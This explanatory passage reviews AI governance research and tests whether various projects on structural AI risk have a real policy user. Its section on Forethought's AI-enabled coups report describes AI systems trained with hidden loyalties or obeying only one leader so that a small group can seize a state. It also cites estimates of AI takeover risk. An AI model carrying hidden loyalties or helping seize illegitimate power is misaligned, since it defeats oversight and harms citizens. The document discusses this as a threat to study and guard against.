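Wallsten's remedy is an independent institute with about fourteen resident scholars, a visitor programme, and a budget of roughly $12 million a year. AI companies and foundations could fund it with an irrevocable $250 million endowment, so they would have no leverage over its findings. It would be some distance from any capital city. The scholars would choose their own projects within a set of shared questions. They would study incentives and institutions, so they would not need access to companies' models.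 Wallsten expects them to publish a yearly assessment of whether safety policies constrain the companies that adopt them, a library of models of competition, scenarios for regulators, and analyses of governance failures.

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost exactly the budget Wallsten proposes for his institute, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff. Wallsten calls GovAI's work valuable, but says that centres like it depend on short grants and have separate missions, which makes sustained work on basic concepts difficult. His institute would employ far fewer people and give them far more time.

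He also lists reasons why his proposal might be wrong:

- Regulation can entrench the largest firms, which can best afford to comply and may use safety arguments to keep rivals out.
- Governing AI development may require control over computing in general, which may be impossible across borders. At least $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached China despite American export controls.
- Existing arrangements, such as aviation regulation and arms inspections, may need only adaptation.
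- Several overlapping bodies may work better than one institute.
- There may be no well-defined problem to analyse, in which case governance will have to develop piecemeal, as it did for the internet.

Wallsten answers by comparing costs. An unnecessary institute would waste about $12 million a year, whereas governments that reached a crisis without the right concepts could lose far more. This comparison leaves out the institute's chance of success. If it had a one-in-twenty chance of producing ideas that governments used in time, those ideas would have to be worth $2.4 billion to justify spending $120 million over ten years. That may be a low bar for a technology this important, but a sceptic will want Wallsten to defend the one-in-twenty chance.

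He does accept a kind of addressee test for the institute as a whole. He says the founders should revise or abandon its design if, after five years, its research has not demonstrably informed a single policy decision, regulation or company's choice. This is in some tension with his view that basic frameworks may take a decade or more. RAND's study of bomber bases changed policy much sooner than its general ideas about deterrence did. Scholars who expected a review after five years would have good reason to take on some work like the bomber study.

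Wallsten also concedes that researchers left to themselves often cannot tell important questions from interesting ones. Nuclear strategists shared the aim of making a catastrophic war less likely, and he sees no equivalent in AI governance. His safeguard is to recruit excellent people and give them good starting questions, so his approach relies heavily on the founders' judgement.

### The case for advocates

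In 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, argued nearly the opposite in a post on the forum LessWrong, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The post opens with "We already know enough to act." In the terms used earlier, it argues that the value of implementation now exceeds the value of information, as it did when dentists kept removing healthy wisdom teeth.

The best evidence for this comes from SaferAI's ratings of AI companies' risk management. The highest-scoring company received 35%, while a company that adopted every good practice already in use at any of its competitors would score 59%. Closing that 24-point gap would require no new ideas, but it would still leave 41 points for practices that no company had adopted.

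The head of CeSIA blames this on ignorance among officials, and estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The estimate is based on two years of meetings, mostly with European and international bodies. The post also reports a search of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, which found "cyber" in 518 of them, biological risk in 32, and "takeover" in one.

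A reader objected that many submissions discussed these dangers in different terms. The reader used an AI model to read them all and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. The head of CeSIA rechecked and replied that only about nine described a threat to humanity's existence. Either way, what organisations chose to write is poor evidence of what ministers have heard.

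The post also argues that the field has too many researchers and too few advocates. It cites a 2025 estimate by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The head of CeSIA would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. Some researchers also brief officials, but if they all spent a tenth of their time on it and were half as effective as professional advocates, the ratio would still be about 2.8.

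The ratio of researchers to advocates cannot show that a field has too many researchers unless research helps mainly by making advocates more effective. A briefing that makes each advocate 5% more effective is worth almost three extra advocates if 56 advocates use it, but only a tenth of one if two do. This is a good reason to ask who will use a briefing before writing it. This reasoning applies less well to research that officials use directly, and GovAI reports that companies and government bodies asked its staff for advice more often in 2025.

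There is some evidence that advocacy works. One campaigner in Canada assembled members of parliament from several parties, who signed a public statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. But the post also cites a study of doorstep campaigning in which ten-minute conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The head of CeSIA concludes that advocates must repeat themselves, preferably through several independent voices. A sceptic could conclude that extra advocates would achieve little, particularly against an industry that had 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI in 2023.

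The post also reports that 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and that the number was doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate it would reach 160 in eleven months. Political will may therefore grow without much help, in which case politicians would be short of workable measures to adopt. The head of CeSIA expects political will to grow too slowly, and counts only about three members who would push for safety even against their own interests.

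Readers raised other objections in the comments:

- One doubted that current best practices would be sufficient. The head of CeSIA replied that applying them is how people would find out, since reports of incidents would show where the practices fail.
- Another argued that legislators should not regulate hypothetical harms, and that effective rules will come only after something goes wrong. The post's answer is that a crisis changes policy only when officials already understand what it means. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments about cyberattacks, most of the officials whom the head of CeSIA met did not go on to worry about anything else.
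- A professional advocate wrote that research on audiences makes each hour of advocacy more productive. In a trial with about 3,500 people, job loss was the harm that people mentioned first, but hearing about it was among the weakest ways of getting them to act.
- Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimate the post had used, said that he now expected a smaller benefit. He had put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carried on as it was, and 7% under a strong international agreement. His newer figure for the agreement is about 19%. All of these numbers are one person's judgement.

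The head of CeSIA wants research to continue, and recommends studying how to persuade policymakers, what regulators should require from companies, and whether advocacy might be doing harm. Most of these studies would pass the strict form of the addressee test, because advocates and regulators would act on the results.

The post makes an exception for causes that are "still genuinely researchy with no clear ask". Gradual disempowerment, which still lacks a plan, fits that description. An advocate can ask a minister to require incident reports from AI companies, but would have much less to ask for after persuading the minister that people were losing their influence over the economy. So the argument for moving researchers into advocacy is considerably stronger for company safety practices than for structural risk.

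### What funders ask for

Funders have to choose between these views whenever they read an application. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large philanthropic funder of the field and supports GovAI. Its *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI governance projects that closed in January 2026, lists "theory of change" first among its criteria, meaning an account of how the proposed work would lead to the funder's goal, here a lower risk of global catastrophe from AI.

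The call also comes close to stating the addressee test when it suggests judging a project's likely usefulness by whether any of the likelier results would have "concrete implications for strategy or policy". This is closer to the wide form of the test, since applicants need not name an actor with a pending choice, and policy need not be the project's main focus. Historical case studies and general analysis of possible threats are eligible. An economist who wanted to measure human influence over the economy could apply, but would have to explain how losing that influence might become catastrophic.

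The British research councils' experience with impact statements suggests that some applicants will exaggerate. Coefficient Giving guards against this by also asking how the project might fail or do harm, although it examines that answer mainly at the second stage. The first form should take applicants no more than an hour. When Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, announced a later call, a reader asked how much of the theory of change had to fit into 2,000 characters. Applicants can tell a plausible story in that space, but they can hardly list the possible results and a response to each.

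The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, has run a programme closer to structural risk. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* describes its subject as the broader societal risks of using AI, beyond what individual models can do, and offers grants of up to £200,000. *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024), a notice for businesses in Northern Ireland, says the programme sought ideas that could help government act. It also invited projects that track how people use AI, so the yearly record of decisions handed over to software, suggested earlier, might have qualified.

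AISI took on part of the researchers' job of finding an addressee. According to AISI's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), its staff would meet grant-holders regularly and introduce them to people inside and outside government. This helps an academic who has a useful measure but knows no officials. However, researchers who depend on a government office for introductions may avoid questions that its officials do not want to hear. The same risk arose with the bank manager, who ruled out some remedies at the first meeting.

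AISI's later Challenge Fund uses another criterion that the addressee test lacks. Raywood reports in SC Magazine UK that the fund gives priority to work that would not happen without its money. This can favour foundational research, because companies and ministries are more likely to pay for answers they need now. But AISI has since brought the fund's priorities closer to its own research agenda, which may narrow the range of questions.

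### Disputes about facts and disputes about time

Better evidence could resolve some of these disagreements.

| Question | What people believe | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do good remedies already exist? | The head of CeSIA thinks so for AI companies. Wallsten finds almost no rigorous evidence that any measure works. | Compare companies' conduct before and after a rule takes effect |
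| Have officials heard the warnings? | The head of CeSIA thinks most have not. The policy writer Dean Ball says that many have, and dismiss them. | Interview a random sample of officials |
| Does research help mainly through papers or people? | Dafoe thinks people. | Ask officials where their advice came from, and follow applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship |

Such evidence would not settle other disagreements, because they are about timing. The head of CeSIA thinks a catastrophe may be only a few years away, while Wallsten wants to give scholars a decade or more. Suppose a good framework takes ten years to develop, and the most important decision is equally likely to come in any of the next twenty years. The framework then has a 50% chance of being ready in time. If the decision will come within five years, the framework will be too late, and a funder should pay for advocates instead,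 provided existing remedies do some good.

Waiting can also make later action harder. Wallsten cites a model by Steven Callander in which policymakers need time to learn about a new industry, but the industry uses that time to gain political power and shape the rules. Wallsten still favours a long programme of research because he thinks rules based on a poor understanding can push a fast-moving technology in a bad direction that is hard to reverse. Ball has a similar worry about acting early. The head of CeSIA answers that if the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two, doing nothing is far more dangerous than a bad rule. Ball thinks that chance is much lower, so more precise forecasts of when decisions will come would not settle their disagreement.

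Dafoe's approach depends least on guessing when governments will need help. Advice on this year's bill may be useless in twelve years, and a framework that takes ten years to develop cannot help next spring. Someone who has spent two years studying how inspectors check treaty compliance can advise a government at either time, provided that they still work in the field and officials trust them.

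## The test applied to published work on structural AI risk

Arguments about whether anyone uses governance research are easier to judge one project at a time. The five lines of work below range from payroll statistics that governments already cite to a mathematical theory that no official has requested.

### Young workers and AI

The most developed measurements concern people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divided the ranking into five groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. The paper therefore reports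 that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. It found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

Firms have mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more of them. Beginners' employment has fallen mainly in jobs where people use AI to take over tasks, and is flat or rising where AI mainly helps the worker. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors present these as descriptive facts, not proof that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, some of it began before generative AI, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

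French results are similar. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer permanent contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

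Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) used a monthly labour force survey to compare employment in November 2022 and December 2025. Employment rose by about 5% among people aged 15 to 29 and by about 10% among those aged 30 to 49. Within each age group, growth did not differ significantly between jobs more exposed to AI and jobs less exposed to it. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a newer study by the agency reached a similar conclusion about hiring.

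These findings conflict less than the headlines suggest. None of the three countries shows a general loss of jobs caused by AI, and young people are doing worse in all of them. In Canada, the population aged 15 to 29 grew by 9% while employment in that age group grew by 5% over roughly the same period. The findings differ on whether exposure to AI predicts which young people lose out, and the choice of age group may explain part of the difference. If the American gap also existed in Canada, but only among people aged 22 to 25, and they made up a third of employees under 30, the gap across all employees under 30 would be about 6%, which a survey could easily miss.

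Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking economies. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each seemed to predict falling junior recruitment when analysed alone. When Lambert and Schindler separated the two, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI largely disappeared. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used Lambert and Schindler's remote-work data in their checks, and the gap they had found persisted. The two causes are hard to separate because jobs that people can do from home are also easier to automate, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) explains.

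An employment ministry deciding whether to help young jobseekers would do the same thing after any of these results, because young people who are unemployed need work whatever the cause. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) reports that unemployment among Canadians aged 15 to 19 passed 20% by mid-2026, and attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that the net effect on jobs is still uncertain, but recommends helping affected workers to change occupation anyway. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, sixteen Nobel laureates joined a call in July 2026 to prepare for AI's economic effects, a month before the latest American estimates came out.

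The results do bear on whom a ministry should help, and how. It could reasonably fill in the sheet like this:

| Finding | People to help first | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| AI is taking over beginners' tasks in office jobs | People aged 22 to 25 entering office work | Retraining, or subsidised first jobs in which AI assists the worker |
| Remote work makes firms reluctant to take on beginners | The same people | Money for on-site training and supervision |
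| Employers are hiring less everywhere | All young jobseekers, starting with teenagers | A general hiring subsidy |

Canada's employment department is a plausible addressee because the Government of Canada has been consulting on youth employment. Its discussion paper cites the August 2025 edition of the American study in a footnote. In France, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires sociales* lists Simon Bunel, a co-author of the Banque de France post, among the speakers at a round-table hearing on whether AI's effects on employment can be anticipated. A forecaster from Unédic, which runs the country's unemployment insurance, also spoke. The footnote and the hearing are conceptual use at most, since neither government has yet made a decision that anyone could trace to the figures.

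The work passes the strict form of the test for the choice of whom to help, but fails it for the choice of whether to help. It is less useful to Canada than it could be, because the department cannot tell whether the results differ because of the two countries or only because of the two methods. This is harder to judge because the Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find a job. Statistics Canada could reduce the uncertainty with a modest study, for a clear reader, that uses payroll or tax records to repeat its comparison for people aged 22 to 25.

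### Indicators of human influence

Employment would be only one part of a measure of how much influence people retain. Kulveit and colleagues, who set out the gradual disempowerment thesis, suggest other indicators: AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital, and the complexity of legislation, which could show that people can no longer follow their own laws unaided. Raymond Douglas, a co-author of their paper, published a list of open projects in May 2025, and the one he most wishes he could do himself is on indicators. He asks which features of the world to track, how to approximate and forecast them, how to allow for important things that nobody can measure, and how to assemble a representative set.

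Most of this is still at the proposal stage. The closest existing example is the AI Economic Indicators, which Brynjolfsson and his co-authors publish so that others can track changes in the employment gap. A national statistics office could publish a wider index that combines measures of the economy, culture and the state into one number.

The first problem on the sheet is in the second column, since nobody would have to do anything if the index fell. Kulveit and colleagues attach no action to any level of their measures, and Douglas lists how to act on the information as an open question. A finance minister could read that human influence had dropped by a tenth and continue with the budget as planned. Every row has the same answer, so the work fails the strict form of the test. It passes the wide form if the researcher states a route that includes a threshold, like the trigger in the 1977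 ozone law.

Choosing the threshold is hard because an average can stay above it even when one part falls sharply. Suppose an invented index has three parts, each starting at 80 out of 100, and a law requires a parliamentary inquiry when the average falls below 70. The economy score drops to 50, the culture score stays at 80, and the state score rises to 84 because more people voted that year. The average is about 71, so there is no inquiry, although people have lost more than a third of their measured influence over the economy. A rule requiring an inquiry when any single part falls below 60 would have caught the fall, but it would also produce more false alarms, because each part is noisier than the average. Economists could study that trade-off now with past data, and a parliament drafting such a law would need the results.

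Making an index a target also changes the behaviour it measures. If the index counted the share of decisions that a person approves, a firm could keep its score high by paying one employee to approve thousands a day. David Duvenaud, another co-author of the disempowerment paper, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that politicians may gradually come to simply pass on the advice of AI systems. An index that counted approvals would still record their decisions as human.

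Douglas warns that governments may themselves have a reason to reduce human influence in the long run. A government with such a reason is a poor addressee for an index that would embarrass it. A parliamentary committee, a court or an independent auditor would be a better one, if the law gives it a right to the data.

### Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025 through Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A coup is a deliberate act, so it is closer to misuse than to structural risk, but the report's argument depends on a structural change. People trying to seize a state have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. AI systems that can do these people's jobs would remove that check.

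The report describes three ways this might happen. A head of state or a company's leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a system that an army later adopts. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack or develop weapons. The report's recommendations include written rules that forbid AI systems from helping such attempts, outside checks for hidden loyalties, and arrangements that prevent a few people from controlling access to the strongest systems.

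AI companies are obvious addressees, because they write the rules for their own models and decide who may inspect them. The rows on the sheet depend on which recommendation a company is considering. A written ban on helping with coups is easy to adopt, so a company would probably adopt it whether the analysis found the danger large or small. Outside audits are expensive and intrusive, and shared access may mean giving up a commercial advantage, so a company would accept those only if it thought the danger serious. The research therefore passes the strict form of the test for audits and shared access, but has little bearing on the written ban.

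The easier recommendation appears to have been taken up. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, the document it uses to train its Claude models, which forbids them to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. The stated reason, which closely resembles Forethought's, is that such seizures have needed the cooperation of many people, and Claude should refuse as a soldier or an official might. The ban covers Anthropic itself, which also fits the report's concern about companies' own leaders. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules for its models ruled out uses that erode participation in civic processes.

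The dates allow for influence but do not establish it. Anthropic's document cites no one for the argument. OpenAI had promised in its 2018 charter, seven years before the report, to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The underlying idea goes back at least to the sixteenth century, when the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only the power his subjects lend him. Two groups who worried about the same danger and had read some of the same political theory could have arrived at similar rules separately.

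A rule more distinctive than a general ban would be better evidence of the report's influence. For example, the case would be much stronger if a company published a procedure for letting outsiders search its models for hidden loyalties and used the report's categories. A simpler method is to ask the people who drafted the rules what they had read, and to ask soon, because the officials Carol Weiss studied could seldom remember where their ideas had come from. Until someone does this, it is fair to say only that the companies' rules resemble the report.

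### Historical parallels

Douglas would also like people to write about past shifts in power. He wants to know how and why influence moved between the economy, culture and the state in a given historical period. He also wants to know what technologies such as the printing press, the internet and recommendation algorithms changed, and how.

In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud uses two historical parallels to answer the objection that people will stay in control of a machine economy because they will own it. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but they shared little in the new wealth. As Duvenaud understands it, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer. Kings began with absolute power and became figureheads.

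Duvenaud offered these illustrations in conversation, and a historian might dispute either. They are also a biased sample, since both concern groups that lost. A useful study would include groups that kept their influence after the economy stopped needing their work, such as retired people. They do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers, and governments find it difficult to cut their pensions. Their position may depend on younger relatives who still work and expect to retire themselves, in which case their example would not apply once nobody's work was necessary. Finding out whether it does would help test the thesis that states look after people mainly because they need them.

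No official's decision depends on why the aristocracy declined, so the project fails the strict form of the test. The wide form allows an addressee like Douglas, a later researcher who has said what he needs and is working on the follow-up. He compiled the list partly from work he would find helpful if somebody else did it well, and he promised comments on the first ten one-page proposals people sent him. He later noted that seven had arrived. He also thinks a capable undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours.

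A few hours of work needs much less justification than a ten-year programme. Under the wide form of the test, the project must still identify the next step, meaning what Douglas and his co-authors would do differently after reading the result. An essay showing that ownership usually protected people who had stopped working would weaken their argument about the economy. The project has a route to affecting their work if they would then revise that argument, but not if they would treat every case as confirmation.

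### A theory of civilisational alignment

The hardest item on Douglas's list is a theory of what he calls civilisational alignment, which is how to keep a whole civilisation serving its members once it becomes far more powerful and stops needing them. AI researchers usually try to align a single system with its users' wishes.

Douglas thinks that institutions shape what people want and how they vote, and that two simple answers overlook this influence. One is that people cannot lose control of civilisation because they are the civilisation. The other is that stronger democracy would solve the problem by giving individuals more say. A healthy democracy has a constitution and courts, and also citizens who want to keep them. The theory would have to describe how a whole and its parts partly steer each other.

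Douglas imagines extending game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to agents that consist of smaller agents and can combine into larger ones. The same equations would then apply to a person, a company and a state. He suggests using the theory to explain, for example, why the US Constitution does not lead to the centralisation of power. He rates the full project as very important and very hard. His best guess is that people will have to wait for trustworthy advanced AI to solve it, though he sees no harm in trying earlier. He also suspects that a solution could be destabilising, perhaps by starting a scramble for power.

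Duvenaud similarly told Wiblin that research on how to align a civilisation receives even less investment, relative to its importance, than research on keeping control of AI systems, but that progress on it is much harder. He added that in one sense the problem is not neglected, because nobody opposes better institutions.

The project fails the strict form of the test because it has no actor or date, and nobody can list the possible results of a theory that does not exist. As Douglas describes it, the project also lacks a likely user, which RAND's deterrence theorists had, so it fails the wide form too.

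If, as he forecasts, advanced AI will eventually do most of the work, the people directing it will need a precise statement of the problem, because a vague question tends to produce a vague answer that nobody can check. A theorist could aim to write that statement, along with a few historical cases that any proposed theory must explain. The addressee would then be the first research group to assign the problem to AI systems, and a sceptic could ask whether that group would want the statement.

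Other researchers are a more immediate audience. One safety researcher who discussed Douglas's list with him admitted to lacking a coherent model of gradual disempowerment, and doubted some of the proposed remedies partly for that reason. A clear formal model might persuade such researchers to work on the problem, or convince them that the problem is confused, and either result would change how they spend their time. The effect would be small, but someone could observe it within a year.

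### The verdicts

The verdicts in this table are this reference's own, and none of the researchers has endorsed them. Several depend on facts that the researchers might correct if asked.

| Line of work | Actor and choice | Documented use | Strict form | Wide form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on young workers | An employment ministry: whom to help, and how | A Canadian government footnote and a French parliamentary hearing | Pass for whom to help, fail for whether to help | Pass |
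| Indicators of human influence | None: no level of any indicator requires action | None found | Fail | Pass if the route includes a threshold |
| AI-enabled coups | AI companies: whether to accept audits and share access | Company rules that resemble the report, with no proven link | Pass for the costly measures | Pass |
| Historical parallels | Douglas and his co-authors: whether to revise their thesis | Seven proposals sent to Douglas, for projects of any kind | Fail | Pass if they would revise it |
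| Civilisational alignment | None | None found | Fail | Fail as described, pass if the aim is a precise problem statement |

The strict form of the test favours the statistics on junior hiring, which are the least directly related to the main danger. The indicators and the theory, which address the loss of human influence most directly, both fail it. A funder who used only the strict form would therefore support good research on the early signs of disempowerment but almost none on disempowerment itself.

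The indicators and the theory also fail for different reasons. The indicators fail because they need a law that doesn't exist, though somebody could draft it in a few months. The theory fails because nobody knows what it would contain. Recording both as a "fail" on a funder's form would hide this difference.

### Who could act together in 2027

Some missing addressees may soon exist. Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, when committees will choose subjects for hearings. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

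Congress could be the addressee for the labour statistics and for the law that an index needs. It could instruct the Department of Labor to open a support programme when official data show a gap of a stated size, but economists would have to tell it which gap to use. In the American data, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors previously reported a 13% gap for July 2025, using a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, while their simpler current measure gives 15% for the same month. A 14% trigger would have been met under the current measure but not under the earlier one. The law would also need the president's signature, so the route should include that as a step a sceptic can question.

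The compact suits research that is useful only if several governments act on it. Common definitions for indicators of human influence are one example, because a country has little reason to limit delegation to AI if it cannot see whether its rivals are doing the same. Checks for hidden loyalties in AI systems, which fall under independent checks, are another. A researcher should fill in one sheet for all the governments, stating what they would agree to after each result.

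A large new survey or a theory that takes ten years will come too late for both opportunities, but a historical essay could be ready in time.

### Redesigning the history project

Duvenaud's question about how kings became figureheads fails the strict form. With some changes, a historian could turn it into a study that passes.

The addressee would be the British officials drafting the compact's passage on human oversight. They could require only that a person approve important AI decisions, or also that this person have independent information, enough time, and freedom to refuse. The stricter version costs firms and public offices considerably more. A monarch who signs laws, like a manager who approves a system's recommendations, has a formal right to refuse but depends on others to explain what is being approved.

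Douglas's broad question about how power moved between social systems would become the narrower question of when a formal right of refusal continues to matter. The historian would list every head of state who could legally veto legislation in 1900, then record whether each office had its own staff and sources of information and whether anyone holding it used the veto over the next fifty years. British bills still legally require the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. American presidents, who have a large staff and an electoral mandate, still veto bills.

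| Result | What the drafters would do |
|---|---|
| Vetoes stayed in use whether or not the office had its own staff | Require a person's approval and nothing more |
| Vetoes stayed in use only where the office had its own staff | Also require independent information and time |
| Vetoes fell out of use in both groups | Stop relying on approval, and limit what AI may decide at all |

The rows differ, so the study passes, provided that the officials confirm that the wording is still open and that they would take evidence from monarchies seriously. They might well dismiss it, and it is better to find that out in a short call than after months in the archives. The historian should also check that the method can distinguish between the rows. There may be only a few dozen cases, and elected presidents differ from hereditary monarchs in much more than their staff, so a pattern could easily have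 another cause.

The redesigned study drops the aristocrats, the printing press and recommendation algorithms because none of them bears on a rule about approval. Kings lost influence partly because parliaments gained control of taxation and parties came to control parliaments. A study that counts vetoes would mostly miss these causes, even though Douglas wanted to understand the slow transfer of power between systems. It would also treat an unused veto as if it had lost its force, when the threat of refusal may have changed what ministers proposed.

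The larger loss is the chance of an unexpected answer, like the one Albert Wohlstetter reached on bomber bases. The redesigned study can show that formal approval fails, but not what should replace it. A historian reading widely about monarchy might conclude that formal approval hardly matters and that influence belongs to whoever funds the state. The officials would then need a clause about revenue, which is not on their list of options.

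The narrow study's finding will also stop being useful for decisions once governments settle the compact's text, while a good account of how rulers lose power would still be worth reading in 2040. The historian can give the study some of that lasting value by publishing the full list of cases with notes on why each veto lapsed. Since the original essays might take only 10 to 20 hours each, a sensible funder would pay for a few first and then design the narrow study around their findings.

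### When a study takes the place of a decision

An addressee may want a study to avoid making a decision, which Weiss called the tactical use of research. Each of the new addressees has reason to do this. A divided Congress can hold hearings on AI and jobs without passing a law. Governments divided over human oversight can still agree to develop indicators of it and present that as progress.

The labour studies are especially easy to use in this way because their results conflict. An official who opposes new spending can cite Statistics Canada, and a campaigner who wants it can cite the American gap. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the field's work as still "in the first inning", which is a fair warning to anyone who wants a final figure but also a ready excuse for waiting. Economists cannot prevent this by hedging more carefully, since every added caveat is a reason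 to commission another study.

A stalling official can fill in an ordinary sheet as convincingly as anyone. The researcher should therefore add a row for a late or inconclusive result, which is the most likely result for much of this work. An official who writes "commission more research" in that row has shown that they lose nothing by delay. If the answer is "begin the hiring subsidy anyway", the official has a real choice to make. The French Treasury gave this kind of answer when it advised supporting workers despite the uncertainty.

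A legislature can write that row into law, for example by having a subsidy for first jobs start on a fixed date unless the commissioned study finds that it would not work. Officials who oppose the subsidy would then want the study finished on time. This arrangement can put a poor policy into effect merely because the researchers were slow, so the law should also give the subsidy an end date.

Some studies commissioned for show are still worth accepting because their data may be useful later, as the acid rain programme's survey of lakes was. A researcher who suspects that a ministry is using a study to delay action can check whether the contract would fund similar baseline data, such as a record of which decisions firms have handed over to AI.
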